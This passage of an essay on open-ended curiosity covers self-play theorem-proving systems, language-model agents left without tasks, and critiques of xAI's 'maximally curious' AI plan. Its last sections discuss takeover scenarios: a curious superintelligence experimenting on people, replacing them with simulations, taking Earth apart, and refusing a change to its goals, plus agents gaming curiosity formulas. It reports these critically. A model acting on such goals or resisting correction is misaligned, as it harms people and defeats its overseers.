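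In 2000 Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described HR, a program that used a small set of rules to build new concepts out of old ones. People had also written the fixed formulas it used to rank the concepts. For example, one formula favoured concepts that took few steps to construct, and another favoured those that had led to many further concepts.

### Minimo

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, removed much more of the human input. Their program, Minimo, starts with the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model that has never seen any mathematics. They ran it separately on propositional logic (the logic of words like "and", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. Each round has four steps:

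1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At every point, the program allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model produces meaningful conjectures, though many are false.
2. The program searches for a proof of each conjecture, using the same model to estimate which steps are promising. It stops after 1,000 expansions of the tree of possible proofs.
3. The program collects whatever it proved by accident. A search for a proof that 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may produce a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. The program stores that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal.
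4. The program grades each proved statement by how probable its proof was according to the model. The least probable 10% count as hard, the most probable 50% as trivial and the rest as easy. The model trains on the proofs and the graded statements, and in the next round the program asks it for hard ones.

The grades depend on what the model can currently prove, so a statement that was hard in one round may be trivial two rounds later. Grading this way keeps the conjectures near the limit of the model's ability. Similarly, the infants in Kidd's experiments watched longest when events were neither too predictable nor too surprising.

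The accidental proofs turned out to be essential. At first the program could prove only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, and when the researchers left out step 3, it ended up with only easy conjectures in all three subjects. With step 3, the proofs got longer over five rounds:

| Subject | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
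| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and from a game that teaches arithmetic in Lean, although it had not trained on either. Only the final version proved that $(n+1)+m=(n+m)+1$, which requires induction.

This is good evidence against the strong version of premise 2, because the model started with only the axioms and learned things that helped it with other people's problems. It counts much less against the weak version, that the supply eventually runs out, because five rounds of 200 conjectures is a short run and the improvements in proving were already getting smaller by the end.

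The conjectures also got harder mostly by getting longer. In group theory, where $e$ is the element that changes nothing, an early conjecture was $e=e$. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\ \text{then } e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$$

If we replace $(g^{-1})^2$ with $e$, both sides contain only $e$, so nobody would learn much from this theorem. Poesia and colleagues explain that Minimo can't add definitions or reuse a theorem it has proved. Every proof has to start from the axioms, so the program can't build new results and concepts on earlier ones the way human mathematicians do.

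### Fermat

A program that can define new concepts has a different problem, choosing which ones are worth developing. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to make a program learn how to choose. Their software environment, Fermat, stores definitions, conjectures and theorems in a network and extends it with rules similar to HR's, nine for definitions and four for conjectures. For example, one rule turns the relation $x\times z=y$ into "there is a $z$ such that $x\times z=y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$. An existing theorem prover then tries to prove or refute the conjectures.

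HR's designers had written its measures of interest by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead searched for a short program that takes a concept and the current theory and returns a score. They wanted the scoring program that led to the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $S_t$ is the theory at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The reward $R$ is 1 if the action produces something on a fixed list and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list contained 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory book. For a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements, it contained 67.

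Their search method, EvoAbstract, runs for 64 rounds, in which a language model writes variations on the most successful scoring programs. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse. The researchers compared the results with random choices, HR's measures, programs that GPT-4o wrote in one go, and FunSearch, which here meant the same search without the reusable pieces. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run.

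| How the program chose | Starting from zero, "add one" and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty measure | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's comprehensibility measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o's programs, on average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

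A learned measure of interest clearly helped, especially when the program started from basic arithmetic. The reusable pieces made less difference. EvoAbstract's lead over FunSearch in arithmetic is far smaller than the variation between its four runs, which had a standard deviation of 10.5. In the other two settings, it improved quickly but levelled off sooner than FunSearch. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in", because the language model wrote less varied programs once it had a stock of pieces it used often.

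The novelty measure did about as badly as random choice, but this isn't strong evidence against novelty. The printed formula counts how many known concepts have the same examples as the new one, so it seems to score the least novel concepts highest.

The program started from zero, "add one" and equality, and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. It also reached powers and primes when it started from basic arithmetic, but even at its best it found only 13% of the list on average. Much of the list depends on primes, and by the time the program had found them, its network was too large for it to pick out useful things to do with them. AM had also reached the primes nearly fifty years earlier, with many more hand-written rules.

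The reward makes Fermat a poor test of endless discovery. A concept that isn't on the book's list earns nothing, however good it is, so the search rewards only rediscovery. The finished scoring program no longer needs the list, but Tsoukalas and colleagues let each theory grow for only a minute.

### Self-play in 2026

The program in Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, can reuse its own theorems, which Minimo couldn't do. It starts with three axioms of propositional logic and the rule that $Y$ follows from $X$ and "if $X$ then $Y$". After each generation of training, it adds some of its theorems to a library, and each of these then counts as a single step in later proofs. The program first throws out special cases of more general theorems. It then chooses the theorems it has most trouble proving again, since having these ready saves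 the most work. If it has tried to prove a theorem $n$ times and succeeded $m$ times, it estimates its chance of success as

$$\hat p=\frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

A theorem with one success in eight attempts gets 0.2 and a theorem with seven gets 0.8, so the first would go into the library before the second.

Over six generations the program found tens of thousands of theorems, and the number was still rising at the end. It proved nine of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, proved about seven. It did better when the researchers gave it the program's library, so the theorems were useful to a quite different system.

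The numbers of theorems added to the library were 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers seem to have set these numbers beforehand, so the decline probably doesn't show that the supply of theorems was running out. A bigger limitation is that the subject was propositional logic, where truth tables settle every question. Success there doesn't show that the same method would keep finding new ideas in number theory.

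Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, report a much longer run of 200 rounds, in which language models produced millions of outputs. One, the Conjecturer, sets problems in Lean, and another, the Solver, tries to prove them. Earlier systems like this tended to stop improving. Bailey and colleagues blame the usual reward, which depends only on how often the Solver succeeds, so the Conjecturer can get a high reward for convoluted problems that teach the Solver nothing useful.

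They therefore added a third model, the Guide, and made the Conjecturer's reward a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If the Solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, except that it is 0 for problems the Solver never solves and for the easiest 30%. $R_{\text{guide}}$ is higher for clearly stated problems that bear on one of 3,323 target problems from collections of human mathematics. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the new problems ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The new problems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Minimo's group theory had gone wrong in much the same way.

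With the Guide, the Solver kept improving throughout the run and eventually solved more of the targets than a model nearly a hundred times its size did with four attempts at each. But when the researchers removed the Guide and stopped showing the Conjecturer the targets, self-play solved no more targets than ordinary training did. The Solver may have learned things the targets didn't measure, though the researchers found no sign of this.

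Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to the share of targets solved after $C$ outputs:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting share, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint and $B$ controls how fast the curve approaches the ceiling. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The formula always has a ceiling, and no system can solve more than 100% of a fixed list, so these figures don't show that self-made problems must run out.

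The loop can also stall because of the Solver. With one common training method, the Solver's answers soon lost their variety, so it solved nearly every problem either on every attempt or on none. The Conjecturer then earned no reward for almost everything it wrote and stopped learning.

A proof checker protects these systems from the kind of model collapse in which errors build up, but it doesn't protect them from dull questions. Theory gives a similar picture. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that the number of theorems a self-play system can prove may grow exponentially from round to round. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and link two of them if every prover of a given kind would do about equally well on both. The system starts with theorems it can prove and moves along the links at random. In the simplest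 case, their main condition is that every finite set of theorems $A$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\ge \deg(A)$$

where $\deg(A)$ adds up the links at each theorem in $A$, $|\partial A|$ counts the links that lead out of $A$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. However much the system knows, a fixed proportion of its links must lead somewhere new. A tree that keeps branching satisfies this, but an endless square grid doesn't. A block of $n$ by $n$ points in the grid has a total of $4n^2$ links but only $4n$ leading out, so the proportion shrinks as the block grows.

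Chen and Li assume that the network of theorems meets this condition, but don't show that real mathematics does. They also accept that exponential growth could consist of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They therefore propose measuring how many theorems lie within a few links of what the system knows. By this measure, six theorems spread over two areas can count for more than six in one area.

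### How near any system comes

None of these systems comes close to unlimited discovery. Barkeshli and colleagues used three language models to rate several programs against their criteria. On the tenth criterion, two of the models rated Minimo as a partial match and the third rated it as a full match. The third rating seems too high, because the criterion requires a program to add its discoveries to its knowledge base, and Minimo's library never grows.

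Ota and colleagues' program has the right kind of loop, but it ran for six generations in a subject with a complete method. Bailey and colleagues' system ran far longer, but it can't meet the criterion without a change to its design. It creates new problems only for targets it hasn't solved, so if it solved all 3,323, it would stop creating problems.

*AutoGraphForge* (September 2026) describes a system that conjectures facts about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. The system tests each conjecture against a database, keeps any counterexamples for the next round and translates the surviving conjectures into Lean. According to the paper, no existing system combines conjecturing, refuting, formalizing and proving in a closed loop for graph theory. The paper says of its own system that "the loop is not yet closed", because its authors have not properly evaluated the proving stage.

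In April 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in very narrow domains. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, but mostly ones that people had asked for. The closed-loop experiments were short and used models far weaker than the one that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so they don't show that closed loops must fail. They are better evidence about current designs than about how much mathematics there is to find.

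### Whether the axioms are already an outside supply

Defenders of premise 2 can object that none of these systems really supplies itself, because people chose the axioms, the formal language and often the training data. AM's reliance on LISP is one example. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a more recent example, a Lean library of 5,375 theorems for research on cause and effect. AI agents reuse the library from one run to the next and can add lemmas that pass automatic checks, but people set its scope and definitions and chose which results to formalize.

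This objection is right about where the systems came from, but it doesn't make the outside-supply argument work. Every mind gets its starting point from somewhere else. A human mathematician doesn't choose her brain or her first teachers. If that were enough to make premise 2 true, it would be true of everyone, but it would no longer follow that a mind must keep exploring. The argument needs a continuing supply from outside, because a mind that needed the world only to get started could stop exploring it afterwards.

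By that test, Minimo and the program by Ota and colleagues supplied themselves for as long as they ran. Strictly speaking, so did Bailey and colleagues' system, since it had its targets from the start, but it also started with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Before the main run, the researchers had read through its problems and rewritten the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The researchers expect that the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns for itself what makes a problem useful. AM had stalled for a similar reason, because it couldn't find new rules of judgement for new fields.

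How much mathematics a program starts with also affects what a long run can show. A model that has read most of human mathematics might recombine it for thousands of rounds before running out, which would look just like endless discovery from outside. A program that starts from bare axioms is therefore a better test, even though its mathematics is much more elementary. Ota and colleagues suggest trying their method on set theory, which has no complete method. If such a run lasted for hundreds of generations, mathematicians could judge the library afterwards without feeding their judgments back to the program, so that their taste would not influence what it discovered.

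## What follows for curious AI agents

A curious agent chooses its own tasks instead of working toward a fixed goal, and it continues for as long as it finds something new to learn. Running one on set theory would be a good test of endless discovery, but most people who build these agents also want them to learn about the world.

If a mind can't produce learnable novelty for itself, the designer has to provide a rich world and keep adding to it. An agent shut in one furnished room would learn what everything in it does and then stop learning. Even a very large world might only postpone that point, as AdA's huge range of simulated tasks seems to have done.

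If mathematics alone can keep an agent interested, a world with little new to learn does it little harm, but the agent may neglect the world it was meant to explore. Experiments in mathematics are cheap, as Arnold said, so an agent with a limited budget has good reason to prefer them. Suppose a day of proving theorems teaches it 100 bits, while a day in a laboratory teaches it 1,000 bits and costs fifty times as much. For the same money, the theorems teach it five times as much. An agent rewarded only for learning would spend its whole budget on theorems, even if its designer wanted it to find a new antibiotic.

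The designer therefore needs some way to tell the agent which of the many learnable things are worth learning.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement may be new and learnable, so a reward for learning progress could keep the agent rearranging it indefinitely. Researchers have written many formulas to exclude such tasks, but agents have tended to satisfy the formulas in useless ways. *OMNI* instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because the model has trained on a vast amount of text in which people mention what interests or bores them.

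Their program tracks how often the agent succeeds at each task, and favours tasks whose success rate has recently changed. It counts falls as well as rises, so that the agent goes back to skills it is losing. The language model reads a list of what the agent can already do and labels the other tasks interesting or boring. If $\ell_i$ is the weight that task $i$ gets for learning progress, the program picks it with probability

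$$P(i)=\frac{m_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j m_j\,\ell_j}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which players gather materials and make tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 of its tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that they treated as impossible. An agent that picked tasks at random would get a learnable one about once in eleven tries. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

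| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's labels | 82 | 14 |

The agent that mostly ignored boring tasks also learned more of them, because harder tasks, such as making a difficult tool, include boring ones, such as gathering wood several times.

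The language model's labels worked almost as well as labels based on the researchers' definition of interesting. But under that definition the boring tasks were repeats of the interesting ones, which made them easy to recognise. The method also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings. In none of these tests did the language model have to judge an unfamiliar activity that might turn out to matter.

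In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed each new task and wrote the code that checks whether the agent has done it. For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife. The agent learned more tasks this way than when tasks were generated at random. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a second check, in which a language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is different enough to be interesting.

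Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that this amounts to asking what a human would want to learn next. An artificial agent has different knowledge and learns differently, so the tasks that would teach it most may not be the ones people find interesting. They also argue that today's language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. They want agents that can estimate this themselves, including in subjects where human intuition is no guide. They accept that all general intelligences might eventually share one idea of what is interesting, but they don't think designers can assume it.

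The objection is only partly right about OMNI in Crafter, because the program measures learning progress on the agent itself. Human taste enters through the labels, which can nearly rule out a task no matter how much the agent would learn from it. A milder penalty would let more of these tasks through, but there are so many boring tasks that the agent would soon be picking mostly those. Suppose there are 99 boring tasks for each interesting one and all have the same learning progress. If the penalty multiplies each boring task's weight by 0.001, the agent spends about 9% of its picks on boring tasks, compared with about 91% if the factor is 0.1.

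Gangloff tested whether language models can predict human taste in mathematics. He had one rate how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem in Mathlib, without showing it the proofs. It rated a theorem that mathematicians had singled out above one they hadn't in 76% to 81% of pairs. His 15 measured features did slightly better, and combining them with the ratings did better still. When the model could read the proofs, it beat the features only on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that advantage to the model's knowledge of the results that people teach and survey.

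This supports Zhang and colleagues' assumption that language models have absorbed human taste. It also suggests why Herrmann and Schmidhuber are worried, since knowing the canon doesn't help much with a subject that has no canon yet. But Gangloff scores every judge by its agreement with people, so we can't use his test to find out whether an agent would learn more by disagreeing with them.

### What language models do without a task

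Researchers have also let language models choose what to talk about, without a reward for learning or a list of tasks. For its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and began using spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages.

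In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average. One conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. The researcher who set up the experiments says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavour but basically all followed the same path. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to behave like this. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in them.

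The two copies went from an abstract subject to near-total repetition, but much of that repetition may have come from making them continue after they had finished. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the emoji and the silence. The outside-supply argument also appears to predict the repetition, because each copy received only the words of a model identical to itself, which gave it little new to respond to.

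Newer models end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which repeated the experiment with seven models and 200 conversations each. About 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations were mainly about consciousness. For Opus 4 the figure was only about 35%, which seems to count the main topic rather than any discussion of consciousness. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared in the models from version 4.5 onwards. Three of the later models had these results:

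| Model | Most common topic | Most common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (about 50%) | Single emoji (about 65%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether its words were a performance (about 46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (about 50%) | Going round in circles about being unable to stop (55%) |

Mythos Preview's conversations stayed coherent and often produced something midway, such as a sonnet about recursion that the two copies wrote together. The copies complained that they couldn't stop, which was fair because each conversation had to last 30 turns. The bliss was evidently a feature of certain models, not of every mind left alone, and the drift into repetition has lasted longer than the bliss did.

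*Overview*, a companion to that summary, describes another test that gave the same model even less new input. A user kept sending only "hi", and Mythos Preview responded by inventing serial stories with recurring characters and ceremonies for each milestone. Nearly everything new in the stories came from the model. So a model that gets little novelty from outside doesn't always start repeating itself right away, though a long serial may repeat the same kinds of events.

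Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave each agent a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next and let it send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next. Szeider ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles per run.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 began with how ants use scent trails to find short routes, then proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. It worked out when the method would be stable, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code, which it could not run. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle.

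The remaining seven runs were mostly philosophy about the agent's own nature. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 went from the ship of Theseus to the Game of Life and then to Gödel's theorems. When the operator questioned the relevance of Gödel, the agent agreed that it had made the connection for aesthetic reasons and changed direction.

All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider takes this consistency as a sign that each model has stable tendencies. But he ran these models with little or no randomness in their word choice, which makes three similar runs weaker evidence.

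The agents also had some instructions. The prompt described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore. The software also warned an agent if its notes became too similar, though this rarely happened in ten cycles. With those reservations, the o3 runs are modest evidence for internal novelty, because the agents kept developing their projects while sending the operator fewer than one message each on average. The agent could have reached the negative pheromone without new data even if computer scientists already knew of it.

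*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a similar agent that sets its own tasks and can take feedback from a user. The agent can read its own source code, keep notes and work on multi-step projects. The paper's goal is agents whose behaviour *appears* unbounded although their programs are bounded, which is a much easier standard to meet than endless discovery.

The models sometimes looked for novelty but often ended up repeating themselves. They readily turned to abstract subjects, but mostly to their own nature, and mathematics came up mainly as a tool or an analogy. Anthropic also had Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks and found no consistent preference for any topic, but a weak preference for easier tasks. An agent that wanted to learn as much as possible would presumably choose harder ones.

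None of this tells us much about whether a curious mind would run out of interest. Developers train language models to predict text and then to be helpful, not to seek learnable novelty. The models in these studies could add to their notes, but the researchers did not retrain them on what they found. Szeider thinks human writing in the training data is the most plausible explanation for what his agents did, and people have written a great deal about artificial minds that wonder whether they are conscious.

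### Whether curiosity would protect people

A powerful agent that cared mainly about learning might keep people around because they are interesting. Elon Musk proposed this as a safety plan when he launched xAI in July 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he said he would make the company's AI "maximally curious" and expected it to be "pro-humanity". In another Fortune (2023) article, he said humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

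Under Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, a mind rewarded for such progress would have a reason to study people for as long as it expected to find shorter descriptions of what they do. People are a promising subject because their behaviour is full of patterns, unlike static, and they keep writing new books and inventing new games. But the reward would stop once the mind had found the patterns, as it would with the digits of pi.

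Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes curiosity and shares Musk's unease about programming in one group's morality. But he points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

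Alexander also expects the interest to wear off. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to less pleasant experiments. He thinks a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and study simulations that need few resources. Later it would lose interest in those too and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

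The details are partly a joke, but the fruit flies are a serious problem for Musk. An AI can want to learn more about something whether or not that thing is well. A defender could say that people behave naturally only when they are free, so a good scientist would leave them alone. That would protect people from only some experiments, and only while the AI wanted to study natural behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply similarly in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As with curiosity, they doubt that a superintelligence would need to value fascination to learn. If it did value fascination, it could almost certainly use our matter and energy to make something it found more fascinating than us. They think the outcome would probably be horrible even if it found nothing more interesting than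 beings like us. An AI that valued us as part of its history might simply keep a digital record of where our atoms had been.

This argument relies on the enormous number of possible minds. If an AI can build any mind it likes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if present-day humans were the most interesting. But a curious agent might want variety, in which case humans wouldn't have to be the most interesting, only different enough from everything else to be worth the resources they use. That is a better version of Musk's claim, although it might justify keeping only a few hundred people rather than eight billion.

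*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* adds that an AI with a basic drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation of which information is worth having. This is plausible if curiosity is one drive among several. But if discovery is the AI's only final goal, the supplement's example of the titanium cubes suggests that the AI would refuse the change, because it would expect to discover less afterward.

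The critics also doubt that anyone could build the AI Musk described. Alexander imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune and passes every test, but its real aim might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and the easiest way to know that is to empty the solar system. Or it might care only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world more complicated. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, argues that giving an AI maximal curiosity would be about as hard as giving it good values, so curiosity offers no shortcut.

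Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something very boring. He suggests random noise, which is the noisy-TV problem. Compression progress avoids that problem, but Looks's pseudorandom seeds are the sort of boring thing Alexander had in mind, and an agent could have as many of them as it had room for.

In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that events have already confirmed this worry. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok made antisemitic accusations and named itself after Hitler. This is good evidence that developers can't reliably get the behaviour they want from an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a truly curious superintelligence would do. On that question, they argue that free and healthy people are an inefficient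 way to produce truths.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. Musk may now rely less on the claim that curiosity will save us. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads him as not very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If this critic's paraphrase is accurate, Musk has given up much of what made the plan attractive.

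### If mathematics is interesting enough

Musk's claim is strongest if the outside-supply argument is right. A curious AI would then need the outside world for novelty, and humanity might be the richest source within several light years, so the AI would have a reason to preserve us. If it can find all the learnable novelty it needs in mathematics, it loses that reason.

How much it loses depends on how fast each supply thins out. Suppose that after $t$ days of studying people, the AI learns $100/(1+t)$ bits a day from them, and that mathematics always yields 1 bit a day. The AI studies people for 99 days and then does mathematics for ever. Now suppose that mathematics thins out too, and yields only $10/(1+s)$ bits a day after $s$ days of work on it. An AI that always chooses the better-paying subject keeps the two rates about equal, so

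$$\frac{100}{1+t}\approx\frac{10}{1+s}$$

and in the long run it spends about ten days on people for each day on mathematics. Both supplies are endless in this second case, yet people keep most of its attention. So it isn't enough for Musk's critics to show that interesting mathematics never runs out. They would have to show that it stays interesting enough to compete.

The numbers are invented, and they concern attention rather than survival. An AI could spend all those days on recordings or simulations. It would need living people only if it couldn't find out what they would do with fewer resources than letting them do it would take. For some processes there may be no shortcut, and watching a person might then take fewer resources than simulating one in full detail. But Alexander's AI uses rough simulations, like the citizens of a computer game who care only about traffic, and these might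 teach it the general principles it wants.

Mathematics would at least give a curious AI less reason to experiment on us, since an agent can study number theory without human subjects. But the agent would still need memory and energy. If it cared only about mathematics, it might ignore people for a long time and then take the Earth apart to build storage for its proofs.
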